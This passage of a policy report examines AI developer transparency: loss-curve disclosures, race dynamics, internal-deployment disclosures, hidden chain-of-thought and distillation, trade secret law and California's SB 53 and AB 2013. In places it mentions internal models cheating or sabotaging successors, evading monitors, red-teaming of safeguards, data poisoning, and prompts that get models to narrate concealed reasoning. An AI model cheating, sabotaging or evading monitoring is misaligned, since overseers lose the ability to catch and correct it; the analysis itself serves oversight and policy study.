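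It is less clear that AI progress as a whole sped up sevenfold. LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the break matches what people already knew. By this account, OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is partly a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

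METR has since qualified the result. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now estimates the acceleration at four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend, and finds no matching break in two broad indices of capability. One explanation it suggests is that models can also improve by making better use of long written answers, which can raise benchmark scores with little change in loss.

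Rivals learned that large improvements in pretraining were still available, and that OpenAI had a stronger model in reserve. This could encourage a company that had focused on other methods to invest more in pretraining. Rivals learned less about the size of OpenAI's lead, because OpenAI measured loss on its own private code and competitors can't run the same test on their models. Mowshowitz adds that loss varies with how a model divides text into pieces and what data it trained on, which makes scores from different companies hard to compare.

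Loss also shows only part of a lead. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because o3 had more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studied 19 reasoning models with public weights and estimated that capability at a given loss rose about half as fast as the best such models' overall capability (52 percent, with a range of 35 to 75). Ivanov isn't sure the estimate applies to the leading closed models. If it does, a rival that matched OpenAI's loss could still be well behind.

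These gaps in what rivals learned may have made the disclosure safer. The public can learn how fast AI is improving from a trend within one company, without competitors learning exactly how close they are. Pachocki wants to go further and make loss comparable between developers, as a basis for shared safety standards. That would be more useful for oversight, but it would also come closer to showing every company the gap between first and second place, which is what makes leaders take risks in the 2013 model.

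The case for a common scale therefore depends on whether developers also agree on limits. Pachocki proposes common limits that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. If developers kept to such limits, a company close behind would gain less by cutting corners. Publishing comparable figures without agreeing on limits would show companies where they stand without restraining them. Mowshowitz says it would be fine at first if companies published scores that can't be compared with each other's, because the most important thing is how each company's own models change. Starting that way seems sensible, because the public could see how fast models are changing before rivals could measure precisely how far apart they are.

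Twelve days after OpenAI's post, its main competitor, Anthropic, published its loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which described this as "responding in kind". Before that, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic did, and both Cotra and Mowshowitz had called on other companies to publish their own figures. Anthropic's response is a fairly clear case of one developer's disclosure prompting another's, which the race to the top requires.

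Anthropic's curve also helped outsiders interpret OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that METR interprets Anthropic's loss as also falling faster in 2026, but with a less distinct break. This is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat, which supports gw's view that some of OpenAI's acceleration was catching up. METR warns that the two companies used different data, so readers can't tell from their curves which company is ahead.

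Kaplan has reservations about basing a limit on loss alone. As Lorica summarises Anthropic's argument, a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and they could use the wait to look for better training methods. Neither company has said whether seeing the other's curve changed its plans. To find out whether the exchange eased the competition between them, outsiders would need to know whether either company later moved a release date, shifted compute between safety and capabilities, or shortened its testing.

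## Information that helps both overseers and competitors

OpenAI's loss curve showed rivals how fast its models had improved, but not how to match that improvement. An overseer may want to know how a company trains its models, how its staff use unreleased ones, and what a model writes while it works on a problem. Some of this information would also help a competitor build a better product.

### Bostrom's case for selective openness

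In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked which kinds of information AI developers should share. At the time, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences. Bostrom thought a little more openness about basic research would probably do good in the near term, but he worried about the final stages of a race to build AI far more capable than people.

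Developers differ in their algorithms, computing power and data. If they all publish their algorithms and code, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them end up close to the leader. Suppose the leader has finished a powerful system and needs another six months to build and test the means of controlling it. With a lead of a year, it can take the six months. With a lead of one month, it would lose first place by waiting, perhaps to a less careful company. Having more developers close to the leader also makes it more likely that at least one will proceed without adequate safeguards. Safeguards that reduce performance raise the same problem. Bostrom imagines a safe system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, which only a developer with a comfortable lead could use without falling behind.

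*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that a faster race leaves less time to use each generation of models for safety research.

A company with a lead can slow down, but it could instead use the extra months to work on its next model. Still, a long lead would make it harder for the company to cite its competitors as a reason for weakening its safety commitments.

Bostrom calls openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. One reason is that developers get plenty of objective feedback on their AI's capability but much less on its safety. They can therefore fool themselves more easily about safety, and outsiders can correct them. He also generally welcomes openness about goals, plans and governance, partly because it could reduce enmity between developers.

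Bostrom is more doubtful about sharing science and source code, because doing so late in the race would shrink the leader's margin. Sharing them early would shrink it less, since the information would probably have spread anyway by the time it mattered. A developer could start open and become secretive later, much as OpenAI did. But if a developer can stop sharing at will, nobody can treat its early openness as a promise to share the eventual benefits of AI, and such a promise is one of the main reasons to want openness. Bostrom doesn't assess data separately, but by his reasoning, sharing it would leave computing power as the main difference between developers.

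He thinks capability information helps governments and the public prepare but may also intensify the race, as the race models predict under some conditions. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) suggests that openness works especially well when the parties can increase it gradually, each responding to the other. OpenAI and Anthropic did something like this when they published their loss curves within two weeks of each other.

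### When a safety technique improves the product

Bostrom approves of sharing safety techniques if they can be separated from techniques that make AI more capable. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, treats the separation as feasible because safety and performance research are "two different research streams". That is a fair description of safety tests and of tools for tracing where AI-generated material came from, which companies are often willing to publish.

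In the usual version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. Safety researchers helped develop the method because it can teach a model to do what people want even when nobody can write down exact rules.

Training on human feedback also made GPT-3 a much better product. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) compared ordinary GPT-3 with versions trained on human feedback. Raters preferred answers from a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred the feedback-trained one about 85 percent of the time. The feedback-trained models also followed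 explicit instructions more reliably, which is useful to both safety researchers and paying customers.

AI safety researchers still disagree about whether work on RLHF sped up the industry much. Critics say it helped turn language models into a mass-market product. Defenders reply that simpler training on good examples would have worked nearly as well, and that someone would have developed RLHF soon anyway.

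The commercial benefit to rivals is partly a drawback, but it also gives them a reason to adopt the method. The safety techniques most likely to spread after publication are therefore often the ones that help competitors most.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) raises a more serious objection to sharing. It argues that some current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a technique that makes AI do what its user wants also works for a user who wants to cause harm. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that safety advances can also advance AI capabilities in general, or help one country catch up with another. Sharing a safety technique is therefore usually, but not unambiguously, good. The case for sharing is clearer for a test that finds a fault than for a training method that gives the user more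 control.

### What companies could say about internal deployment

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes 15 disclosures about the models developers use for their own most sensitive work, including AI research, writing training code, generating training data and evaluating other models. The disclosures cover these models even if the public can use them too, because a flawed or compromised model could still put vulnerabilities into the company's code or corrupt its successor's training data.

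Four of the disclosures concern capabilities:

- how internal models are related to public ones, which helps outsiders infer what safety training they had
- their scores on a few benchmarks relevant to automating AI research
- any large differences from public models in areas such as hacking
- the share of the company's internal AI use that goes to these models, measured in computation or text processed, which suggests how fast it is automating its own research

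Commercial concerns are strongest for this kind of information. A rival could learn about a new training run well before release, or see a shift in computing power and speed up its own automation in response. Running the benchmarks reliably also takes considerable work. Charnock and colleagues suggest telling auditors and regulators first and the public after a short delay, or publishing figures that show a trend without the underlying amounts.

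Three disclosures cover how the models are used: which tasks they do, how long they typically work without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Long unsupervised runs and unreviewed changes leave more room for mistakes or sabotage. A detailed list of tasks might show a rival where in the training process AI helps most, so the paper recommends giving the public a general description instead.

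The proportion of changes that experts review may be the best item in the proposal. It bears directly on whether a faulty model could damage its successor, and a competitor can't build anything with it. Publishing it could still do some harm if a low figure encouraged other companies to review less.

Another three concern safety measures: which ones protect against the internal models, how the company has tried to defeat those measures, and how the models score on tests of misaligned behaviour and of how easily people can monitor them. Outside experts can find weaknesses that a company has missed. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

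A precise description of those systems could also help a thief or a model trying to evade them. Charnock and colleagues therefore distinguish alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch violations, and consider alignment practices safer to describe in public. This makes sense for security, but companies often have a stronger commercial reason to keep alignment practices secret, because a rival would probably gain more from a training method like RLHF than from a description of another company's safeguards.

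The last five disclosures concern governance: prohibited uses, rules and reporting channels for staff, which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond, how it reviews its practices, and roughly how many employees have access. The number with access helps outsiders judge the risk that a few insiders could misuse a powerful system. Competitors learn little of commercial value from these disclosures, but the answers may embarrass the company. It might also avoid examining its practices closely so that it has nothing bad to report, or justify its rules by pointing to a rival with weaker ones.

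Charnock and colleagues would start with four items: the behaviours a company monitors and its planned responses, its safety measures, the proportion of training changes that experts review, and how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public ones. The first three are good choices, but the fourth is harder to defend as low-risk because disclosing it can reveal to rivals that a stronger model exists and what it does well. Developers sometimes volunteer this information anyway. Anthropic described a leap in its Mythos model's hacking ability before releasing the model, and reported that an early version had made its staff four times as productive on average.

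The paper concedes that greater transparency could intensify competition but considers the risk minimal, because regulators and outside evaluators would be better able to oversee developers. This doesn't fully answer the concern, since better oversight of one company won't stop another from reacting to what the first discloses, especially if the second is in a country with different rules.

The timing of reports can also reveal information to rivals. Charnock and colleagues propose a new report every 90 days, or sooner if a company significantly changes how it uses its models. Rivals who saw an unscheduled public report would know, even before reading it, that the company had made such a change. To avoid this, the company could send the early report to regulators in confidence and release the public version on the regular schedule.

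None of this shows whether a report is true. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because their statements form a written record. But a record deters a company only if somebody might later discover the facts, which usually requires access to the models and the systems around them.

### Why developers hide their models' reasoning

Many models now write out intermediate steps, which developers call a chain of thought, before they answer. This text may show that the model intends to cheat on a task. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and final answers. Outside researchers would like to read models' chains of thought for the same reason.

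When OpenAI launched its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the raw text. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning. Monitoring is a reason to hide the raw text because written reasoning is a good guide to what a model is doing only if the developer hasn't trained the model to make that reasoning look acceptable. Without such training, the text may contain things the company doesn't want customers to see.

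The risk of upsetting customers is a good reason not to show raw reasoning to every user, but it doesn't apply to safety researchers, who want to see the upsetting parts. Competitive advantage better explains why OpenAI would withhold the reasoning from researchers. OpenAI cited competition alongside other considerations without saying how much each mattered, as it had with GPT-4.

The competitive risk comes from distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the usual procedure for reasoning models. A strong "teacher" model solves a set of problems, and the developer trains a smaller "student" model on the problems and the teacher's reasoning and answers. The reasoning gives the student examples of how to reach an answer. According to the Frontier Model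 Forum, people also collect reasoning for harmless purposes, which makes hostile distillation hard to detect.

A useful set of training examples can be small. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to further train one of Alibaba's models. A safety researcher might reasonably want a sample of that size, so a developer can't make raw reasoning harmless by publishing only a little of it.

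Hiding a model's reasoning gives only partial protection, since competitors can still train on its answers. *TraceForge* (2026) also generates reasoning for a student model to learn from, without reconstructing the teacher's original reasoning.

### The accusation against six Chinese companies

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies claimed this was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*.

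The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes the alleged methods, which included fraudulent accounts and a grey market of resellers that hid where requests came from. The agencies said MiniMax had extracted written reasoning. They also described prompts that asked a model to imagine and narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, to get around the developer's decision to hide the model's reasoning. They thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns but did not say it had directed them.

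The Associated Press (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless. The ministry said that companies around the world, including American ones, commonly used distillation, and accused the United States of "double standards". None of the six companies responded to The Next Web's requests for comment.

The agencies accepted that distillation has legitimate uses, and American companies disagree about how to treat it. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that in July, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face urged policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorised data collection. Distillation is not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models.

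It is also unclear how much distillation helped. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the answer, claims that three of the companies used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Just Security. If accurate, this is strong evidence of large-scale collection, but it doesn't show how much the resulting models improved.

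The alleged campaigns collected outputs from products that the American companies sell. Withholding safety reports to prevent distillation would therefore protect very little, because a rival can learn much more by using the model. Raw reasoning is different because competitors can train on it directly.

One of the agencies' proposed defences could interfere with outside safety research. They suggest that developers subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers. The Next Web points out that ordinary customers could get worse answers by mistake. An independent researcher whom the company had not recognised could also get worse answers, and might then publish test results for a deliberately weakened model.

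### Six kinds of information compared

The ratings below are this report's own judgments, not findings from Bostrom, Charnock or other sources. They assume that a developer publishes the information in full.

| Information | Value for safety | Value to rivals | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals and governance | Medium | Low | Outsiders learn who can stop a release, though they can't easily check intentions. Rivals gain no technical help. |
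| Safety techniques | High | Low to high | Other developers can adopt them directly. Some, like RLHF, also make a product more attractive. |
| Human review of internal models' work | High | Low | The figures show how many changes to future models go unchecked, but not how those changes work. |
| Capabilities of unreleased models | High | Medium | Governments get an early warning. Rivals learn what is possible and may speed up, but still have to work out how to do it. |
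| Raw written reasoning | High | High | Researchers can look for deception that a summary might omit. Rivals can use the same text for training. |
| Source code and training methods | Medium | High | Experts could find flaws, but competitors could copy years of work. |

The case for publication is strongest for information about governance and human review. Publishing a broad description of an unreleased model after a short delay would preserve much of the warning while giving rivals less notice. Raw reasoning and source code are better shared only with a small group of evaluators who agree to keep them confidential. Details of safeguards may need similar treatment even when they have no commercial value, because an attacker could use them.

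## Trade secret law and mandatory disclosure

A developer that discloses voluntarily can leave out whatever would help its rivals. A legislature that requires disclosure has to decide whether to allow the same omissions. California's law on frontier developers, SB 53, lets them remove trade secrets from the documents they must publish. Its law on training data, AB 2013, has no exception for trade secrets, and xAI is challenging it in court.

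### What counts as a trade secret

Almost any information can be a trade secret if a company keeps it secret, for example with security measures and confidentiality agreements, and it is commercially valuable because competitors don't have it. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) lists many kinds of information at AI companies that could qualify, from training data and compute to research ideas and business strategy.

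Knowledge of what doesn't work can also be a trade secret. If a developer spends six months on a training method that fails, a rival that hears about the failure can avoid spending six months on it too. The fact that a developer has achieved a particular capability can also qualify, because rivals who learned of it would know the capability is achievable. A procedure for testing models can qualify too, if it is better or cheaper than the ones competitors use.

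General descriptions are harder to claim as trade secrets than specific details. A recipe lets a competitor copy the product, as Hattingh (2026) explains in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, but a general account reveals much less. A developer could plausibly claim the exact rule it uses to filter training data as a trade secret, but it would struggle to claim the fact that it filters the data at all.

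AI companies depend heavily on trade secrets. Micah Musser (2026), a law student and former AI policy analyst, explains why in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*. Copyright requires a human author, but a model's weights come from a mathematical training process. Patents require a specific invention, which excludes many abstract ideas about algorithms. Much of the progress in AI also comes from better data, more computing power and accumulated know-how. Unlike a patent or copyright, a trade secret ceases to exist once the public knows it.

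A company that asserts a trade secret in court normally has to convince a judge, but a company that removes a passage from a safety document to protect a trade secret may never have to. In June 2026, a federal judge dismissed xAI's trade secret suit against OpenAI, finding that xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*.

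### How redactions can empty a safety framework

Hattingh's 2025 article discussed draft bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan that would have required developers to publish their safety frameworks. Each bill would have let a developer redact whatever it considered necessary to protect its trade secrets, and Hattingh saw two dangers in this.

One danger is that a legitimate redaction may remove what readers most need. Suppose a developer invents an efficient new safety test that a competitor could reconstruct from its basic premise. The developer could redact the whole procedure and still comply with the law. The other danger is that a company can label information a trade secret when it wants to hide it for some other reason, because the legal definition of a trade secret is broad and usually only a court can settle whether something meets it.

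A published framework might read: "We test whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen by [method removed]. We add safeguards if the model scores above [threshold removed]." Readers would know that the company has a test and a threshold, but not whether the test is demanding or the threshold is low. They also couldn't check later whether the company had followed its own rules.

Hattingh proposes two remedies. The first, a public-interest limit, would bar a developer from using trade secrecy to withhold information that the public needs to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. The developer could still redact the information on other grounds, such as national security, and the law could keep model weights exempt.

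The second remedy is a procedure for contesting redactions. The developer would send its redactions and its reasons to the state attorney general, who could challenge them. The developer would get a hearing, could suggest another way of informing the public, and would then publish the corrected document. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals and several states' rules on fracking already let the government challenge secrecy claims, and the chemical rules also let members of the public ask for a challenge.

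Hattingh considers the public-interest limit more important. The limit would probably do little without the procedure, because each developer would decide for itself what the public needed to know.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets a developer make redactions that are "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as that reason allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

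The attorney general can argue in court about whether a redaction was "necessary", and the five-year rule means the evidence should still exist. But the clause contains neither of Hattingh's remedies. It makes no exception for information the public needs and requires no routine review of redactions. To contest a redaction, an attorney general would first have to suspect a problem with it from the public version alone.

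Developers may also have little need to redact. SB 53 requires them to describe their approach to matters such as danger thresholds, and to publish summaries of their risk assessments. A company can often leave a sensitive test procedure out of a summary. Unlike a redaction, the omission isn't visible, and the company doesn't have to justify it. Stricter redaction rules would therefore achieve little unless lawmakers also specified what a summary must contain.

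Trade secrets also affect how the state shares reports of serious incidents, which developers send to the state rather than publish. As Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains, state officials may share these reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first consider the risks to the developer's trade secrets. This seems a better balance than the redaction clause, because officials rather than the company decide how much weight to give the company's interest.

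### The developers' case for secrecy

The usual argument for protecting trade secrets is that companies invest more when competitors can't copy the results. According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026), xAI told the court that AI developers spend significant time and money finding high-quality training data and that California's AB 2013 would "gut the AI industry".

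The argument can also apply to safety work. Suppose a better test for dangerous capabilities costs $10 million to develop. It saves the company $8 million in other testing and gives it an advantage worth $4 million as long as no rival has it. The company gains $2 million if it can keep the test secret and loses $2 million if it has to publish it. A rule requiring publication would then discourage the company from developing the test, leaving the public without it. But this argument supports protecting the details of a method much more than it supports hiding its results or the threshold at which the company would act.

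Security is the other main argument. Besides the risk of distillation, Musser describes membership inference attacks, in which an outsider uses carefully chosen inputs to work out whether a model was trained on particular data. An attacker who knows where a company collects its data could also plant manipulated material there to make models trained on it misbehave, which is called data poisoning.

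These are good reasons to withhold some details from the public, but withholding them doesn't require strong trade secret rights, because SB 53 lists cybersecurity and public safety as separate grounds for redaction. A developer could still redact on those grounds if California adopted Hattingh's public-interest limit.

### When forced disclosure takes property

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution could limit a state's ability to override trade secrets, because it forbids the government to take private property for public use without compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property for this purpose.

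Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) data about its pesticides in order to sell them. Under a 1978 amendment, the agency could use a company's data when it assessed competitors' products, and could publish data on health and safety. The Court's answer depended on what the law had led Monsanto to expect when it handed the data over:

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said then | Could later use or disclosure be a taking? |
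|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No promise of secrecy | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Secrecy for data that Monsanto marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| From October 1978 | The agency could use and disclose the data | No |

The Supreme Court agreed with Monsanto that trade secrets can be property protected by the Takings Clause, but it left the law in force. Hattingh overstates the company's victory by writing that the Court struck down part of the statute. The Court instead told Monsanto to seek compensation, and as Musser notes, it accepted a system in which companies had to take their claims to arbitration before going to court.

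In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to submit their products' ingredients and let the state publish the lists where this "could reduce risks to public health". Nobody had promised the companies secrecy, but Hattingh explains that the court inferred a reasonable expectation of it from a long legal tradition of letting tobacco companies keep their ingredients secret. The state also offered no way to claim compensation.

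The two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One thought that publishing a trade secret destroys all its value and is therefore automatically a taking. The other applied the Supreme Court's *Penn Central* test, which weighs the economic loss, the owner's reasonable investment-backed expectations, and the character of the government's action.

Musser knows of no other case in which a court has invalidated a whole statute for taking trade secrets. With only one known case, decided by a divided majority, nobody can predict with much confidence how a court would treat a demanding AI disclosure law. The First Circuit's decision also doesn't bind the courts that hear cases from California.

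### How today's exemptions could limit later laws

Because expectations weigh heavily in these cases, Hattingh worries that today's redaction clauses will make stricter laws harder to pass later. If states always let AI companies withhold trade secrets, even those that concern catastrophic risks, the companies can eventually argue that they invested with the expectation of secrecy. A public-interest limit would keep this expectation from forming, even if the attorney general seldom used it.

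The worry is reasonable, but the third row of the Monsanto table suggests a limit to it. The company could not expect secrecy for data it submitted after the law changed. A state could likewise announce that, from some future date, developers must disclose certain facts about new models. Many AI secrets also lose their value faster than a cigarette recipe does, so protection for old secrets would matter less over time. Today's exemptions may therefore delay stricter rules more than prevent them. The risk is greater if a law covers existing models, or if other courts infer expectations of secrecy from tradition as freely as the First Circuit did.

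Developers may have the strongest expectations of confidentiality under a different part of SB 53, which requires large developers to send summaries of the risks from their internal use of frontier models to the state. The state keeps these summaries confidential and exempt from public records requests. This closely resembles the middle period in the Monsanto case. If a later legislature decided to publish old summaries, developers that had relied on the promise of confidentiality would have a good claim for compensation.

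Musser suggests that a state could reduce the risk by making disclosure a condition of a benefit such as a licence and by not promising secrecy, although some scholars think it would be unconstitutional to make a company give up its property rights in exchange for a licence. The state could also offer arbitration, so that a company with a valid claim would get money and the law would stay in force. Courts have traditionally given states more freedom when they protect public health or respond to an emergency, which might help a state defend rules on safety testing.

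Musser also argues that lawmakers turn to transparency too readily because they find it hard to agree on rules of conduct. A law could limit how a model may perform in a test without requiring the company to publish how it trained the model. Somebody would still have to check the result, but it wouldn't have to be the public.

### California's training-data law

AB 2013 is the first of these AI laws to lead to a major court fight over trade secrets. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems (those that produce content such as text or images) that the public in California can use, including systems released since January 2022. It applies to companies of any size.

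Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training data covering 12 topics. These include the datasets' sources or owners, their number of data points, when the developer collected them, and how it cleaned or processed them. Developers must also say whether they bought or licensed the datasets, whether the datasets include copyrighted material or personal information, and whether they used synthetic (machine-generated) data. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* reports that the bill's author, Jacqui Irwin, said consumers could use the information to compare competing systems.

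The first summaries disclosed very little. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) compares those of OpenAI and Anthropic and finds that neither names a specific dataset. Both list broad categories, such as publicly available information, data from partners, data from users and synthetic data, and both say some of the material may be subject to copyright. Anthropic's more detailed summary goes through the topics one by one and says the company gathers public web content with a general-purpose crawler, a program that visits and copies web pages. OpenAI doesn't say how it collects public data.

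xAI published its own summary on 30 December 2025, the day after it sued California to block the law. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, it also names only broad groups, including public internet data and third-party material. An illustrator who wanted to know whether xAI's model Grok had trained on a particular drawing couldn't find out from a summary this general.

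xAI says its summary reveals no trade secrets but that full compliance would require more. If the summary is detailed enough to comply, the law has cost xAI no secrets. If it isn't, then OpenAI's and Anthropic's summaries may be inadequate too, since they are similarly general. The law doesn't say how much detail a "high-level summary" needs, and California has not ruled out enforcing it against xAI.

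### Why the court refused to block the law

xAI called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. It made two versions of the property claim. In the first, the state was simply appropriating its trade secrets. In the second, the law interfered with them so severely that it failed the *Penn Central* test.

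Hattingh thought the first claim unlikely to succeed, because a high-level summary need not reveal the methods that give xAI an advantage. The second claim was more conventional. It helps xAI that the law applies to models the company had already released, so xAI can't avoid the duty by leaving the Californian market now. But the AI industry was so new when xAI developed its methods that the company could hardly have assumed it would never be regulated, and California has long required companies to disclose information, such as the chemicals in cleaning products.

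The public's interest in training data goes beyond that of consumers. Hattingh notes that information about the data's sources can help outsiders assess the risk that the data was poisoned or that a model saw the test questions during training. According to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), AI researchers similarly argued to the appeals court that nobody can meaningfully assess a model without basic information about its training data.

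On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that Bernal accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but found that xAI had not identified any of its own precisely enough. The company argued that differences between companies' datasets matter to competition, but did not allege that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal as writing that xAI relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals".

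A company has to describe a secret to prove that it has one, but courts can accept such evidence under seal, so xAI could still try to provide it. Bernal ruled only on whether xAI was likely to win, and better evidence could lead to a different ruling.

xAI may have reasons for secrecy other than competition. In November 2026, two publishers and a group of authors filed three suits alleging that the companies behind Grok used pirated books to train it, according to Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books*. A detailed list of datasets would be useful to people bringing such suits as well as to rivals. This doesn't show that xAI's secrecy claims are insincere, but it is a reason to have somebody independent check them.

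### The free speech claim

xAI came closer with its argument under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. The outcome depends largely on how strictly a court examines the law. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule, and laws often fail. Under intermediate scrutiny, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. Courts can apply a more relaxed test to some requirements to state plain facts about a product.

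Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech, because they inform people who are deciding whether to use a product, and applied intermediate scrutiny. He thought it strained credulity for xAI to argue that no consumer could use information about a model's datasets to evaluate it. But he found too little evidence to decide whether California had demanded more than it needed. He concluded that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on this point, which was not enough to block the law.

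xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It wants strict scrutiny and argues that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect. California replies that the law covers "classic commercial speech", in a brief that MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises a supporting brief in which the institute, which works on free speech, favours the relaxed test for accurate information about commercial products.

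The appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Developers must publish their summaries in the meantime. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, so the constitutional questions will remain open whoever wins.

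A Ninth Circuit decision on climate disclosure, issued nine days before the hearing, gives some idea of which mandatory disclosures the court might allow. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) reports that the court let California require large companies to disclose emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. The court found that two other requirements probably violated the First Amendment. One covered emissions by suppliers and other third parties, which companies could often only estimate. The other made companies report how climate change might affect their finances, which required predictions and value judgments on a politically contested subject.

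Most of what AB 2013 requires looks like the first kind of disclosure, since a developer knows which data it used and when. A developer may know less about whether someone else's dataset contains copyrighted or personal material, so xAI could try to compare disclosing that to disclosing suppliers' emissions.

SB 53 could be more vulnerable to a compelled speech claim. Results of past safety tests are facts about a company's own product, but an assessment of catastrophic risk involves predictions, and a company could argue that the state is forcing it to express an opinion. California could respond that SB 53 lets each developer choose its own thresholds and methods. Hattingh is probably right that SB 53 is safer than AB 2013 against a property claim because it exempts trade secrets, but that exemption doesn't protect it against a compelled speech claim.

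For this reason, Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* describes the speech claim as the greatest threat to other states' AI laws. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose organisation supports California in the case, expects the state to win. He also warns that repeated requests to suspend such laws could interrupt them unpredictably. A few months without disclosure could matter a great deal when models improve quickly.

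### Confidentiality under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act lets regulators see more than the public does. The Act's preamble says that the public summary of a model's training data should be broad in scope rather than technically detailed, partly to protect trade secrets. Regulators can request much fuller technical documentation. They must keep any trade secrets in it confidential, but a developer can't withhold the documentation merely because it contains them.

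AB 2013 has no equivalent confidential channel, since it requires developers to post all the covered information on their websites. Hattingh counts this as a point in xAI's favour, because disclosure to a regulator might serve some of the public's interest without informing competitors.

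## What transparency laws require and which developers they favour

The European Union has had rules for developers of the most capable AI models since August 2025, and California has had its own since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, start to apply on 1 January 2027. All four make developers explain how they manage severe risks, but they differ in which developers they cover and how much competitors can read.

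### Who must disclose, and to whom

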